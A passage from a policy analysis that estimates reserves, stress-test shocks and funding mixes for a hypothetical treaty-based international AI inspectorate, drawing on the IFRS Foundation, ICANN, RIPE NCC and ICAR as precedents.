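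Most of the replacement funding has also been temporary. Canada budgeted C$8 million in 2022 for the Montréal office's start-up costs and in June 2026 promised another C$10 million over five years, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Government of Canada renews support to the International Sustainability Standards Board office* (2026). Two months later, IFRS Foundation's *Trustees announce five-year plan* (2026) reported that commitments from governments, philanthropies and other contributors, together with sales, were enough to fund the ISSB through 2031. The ISSB will move to a long-term funding model only after that, which extends its start-up period from five years to ten.

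If the same thing happened to the invented body, its founders would have to find up to $750 million for years 6 to 10, more than their original $530 million. Compulsory dues should make that less likely, since the IFRS Foundation has no such dues and its trustees cannot make any country pay. But France and Spain were late because they were setting up official funding systems. Every member of an AI treaty would have to do the same, so the founders should expect some members to start paying a year late.

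### How large a reserve

The $75 million reserve in the table equals six months' spending, which is low by the standards of organisations that publish rules on reserves. ICAR, an international body that sets standards for livestock records, also requires a reserve of six months' operating costs in its *Reserve Policy Statement* (2024), with half held in cash or assets that can quickly be turned into cash.

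Two organisations that help run the internet keep larger reserves. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, must hold at least 60 percent of a year's budget and aims for 80 percent, according to BTW Media's *RIPE NCC's reserve in months, not millions*. If the reserve falls to the minimum, RIPE NCC needs a plan to refill it. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, has a minimum reserve of 12 months' spending, according to its *Finance and Planning Update* (2026). Its board has since approved a target of 16 months and a maximum of 21, according to CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures*.

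| Rule | Reserve as a share of yearly spending | Equivalent for the invented body |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR target | 50% | $75 million |
| RIPE NCC minimum | 60% | $90 million |
| RIPE NCC benchmark | 80% | $120 million |
| ICANN minimum | 100% | $150 million |
| ICANN target | 133% | $200 million |

The IFRS Foundation held £49.2 million at the end of 2025, enough to cover about nine months of costs. Its managers calculated that it could pay its bills for 18 months if all revenue fell by a quarter, or if every contribution without a contract stopped. If it cut no spending, its revenue would have to fall by about 57 percent for its cash to run out by June 2027. An AI body should publish the same kind of test each year, because the reserve it needs depends on how much income it could lose at once.

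Building the reserve from early dues requires no extra start-up money, but it works only if the treaty takes effect on time. The founders could instead pay for the reserve themselves, at $25 million a year in years 3 to 5. That would raise the start-up money by 14 percent, from $530 million to $605 million. A better arrangement would combine the two. The founders would place $75 million with a trustee at the start of year 3 and take it back as the dues came in. They would have to commit the full $605 million, but if members paid on time, they would lose only some interest on the extra $75 million.

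Refilling a reserve is harder than filling it the first time, because the body is by then spending all its income. In 2018 ICANN adopted an eight-year plan to build its reserve up to 12 months' costs, and it reached that level five and a half years early. According to ICANN's announcement, $36 million came from auctions, $13 million from investment gains and $11 million from surplus funds. An AI inspectorate would have nothing similar to auction, which was the source of 60 percent of ICANN's money. It could refill an empty $75 million reserve in five years by adding $15 million a year to members' dues, a rise of 20 percent.

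The reserve also has to be available when the body needs it. In 2008 the IASC Foundation split its bonds into four roughly equal parts, one maturing in each of the next four years, so that it would receive some cash each year if its new funding faltered. ICANN keeps another three months' costs in a separate operating fund, which it fills first (ICANN, 2025). The invented body would need about $37.5 million for a similar fund. Without one, it might spend half its reserve on salaries while waiting for late dues, and have only half left when an emergency came.

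### Three shocks and a late levy

Suppose three things go wrong in year 7. The largest member, which pays 22 percent of the dues, leaves, and the body loses $16.5 million a year. Developers submit half as many models for review, which reduces fee income by $12.5 million. A court suspends the levy for a year, which costs the body $50 million. The total loss is $79 million, $4 million more than the reserve. The body would save about $5 million in direct costs on the reviews it did not carry out, so it could just get through the year, with about $1 million left.

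Year 8 would be difficult even if the court restored the levy. Income would be $121 million, and the body would have almost no reserve to cover the missing $29 million. It could save about $30 million by postponing equipment replacement, but after a year or two its chips would be too old to test new models. The remaining members would have to raise their dues by 28 percent to restore their own part of the budget. The reserve therefore gives them about a year to agree on the increase.

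These losses could also have a common cause. If the United States were the member that left, Congress might repeal the American levy law at the same time, and the levy would not come back after a year. Other members could then raise the rate on sales in their own markets, but that would take time. The court case is easier to guard against, because the treaty could keep the levy in force until lawmakers corrected any fault, as the EU's General Court did with the platform fee.

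A levy that started two years late would leave a gap of $100 million, $25 million more than the reserve. The body can avoid most of that risk by waiting to hire more staff until the levy laws are in force. Dues and fees together would bring in $100 million a year from year 6, enough to cover its year 5 running costs, so it could stay at its year 5 size without drawing on the reserve. However, it would carry out fewer inspections than planned for two years and delay saving for new equipment.

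### All state money or all industry money

The founders could choose a simpler budget. States could pay the whole $150 million in dues, and the body would review developers' models for free. Or industry could pay the full amount, with $25 million in fees and $125 million through the levy. The table shows how the same three shocks would affect each budget.

| | Mixed income | All from states | All from industry |
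|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member leaves | –$16.5 million | –$33 million | No direct loss |
| Reviews halve | –$12.5 million | No loss | –$12.5 million |
| Court suspends the levy for a year | –$50 million | No loss | –$125 million |
| Income left after all three | $71 million | $117 million | $12.5 million |
| Available with the $75 million reserve | $146 million | $150 million, with $42 million still in reserve | $87.5 million |

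To see what each budget could still pay for, suppose the body normally divides its $150 million as follows:

- $50 million for inspections
- $30 million for replacing equipment
- $25 million for model reviews
- $20 million for receiving incident reports, keeping records and guarding model weights
- $15 million for administration
- $10 million for standards

With the reserve, the mixed budget would pay for every task that year, and so would the state budget. The industry budget would cover incident reports, security, administration, standards and the remaining reviews. That would leave $22.5 million for inspections, less than half the usual amount, and nothing for equipment.

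The differences are larger if the body has already spent its reserve. State money would still pay for everything except new equipment. The mixed budget would keep the laboratory open but leave only about $6 million for inspections. Industry money would not cover the $20 million for incident reports and security. None of these budgets includes the voluntary contributions that Curl warns against relying on, but the industry budget would still fail to pay for the core functions. Compulsory payment is therefore not enough if nearly all the money depends on one law.

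State money does best in this comparison partly because two of the three shocks affect only industry payments. The result would reverse if the United States and China both stopped paying permanently. A body funded entirely by states would then lose $63 million a year and use up its reserve in about 14 months. After that it would have $87 million a year, which would cover its other work and only $17 million of inspections, with nothing left for new equipment. The mixed budget would lose $31.5 million a year, so the same reserve would last 29 months. The body could then continue almost all of its work if it stopped replacing equipment. Industry money would not fall, provided the levy did not depend on American or Chinese law.

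That second shock deserves more weight than the court case, because neither country signed the September call for an international institution, and a treaty cannot stop a state from leaving, though a well-drafted one can keep a levy running during a lawsuit. Mixed income is therefore the safest of the three, although its levy is large enough to cause trouble. Moving $25 million from the levy to dues would reduce the combined loss from the first three shocks to $59.5 million, well within the reserve, but would raise the yearly loss from an American and Chinese departure to $42 million. Founders who expected both countries to stay out from the start could choose this version and divide the dues among the other members. If the two countries joined but seemed likely to leave, the larger levy would be safer.
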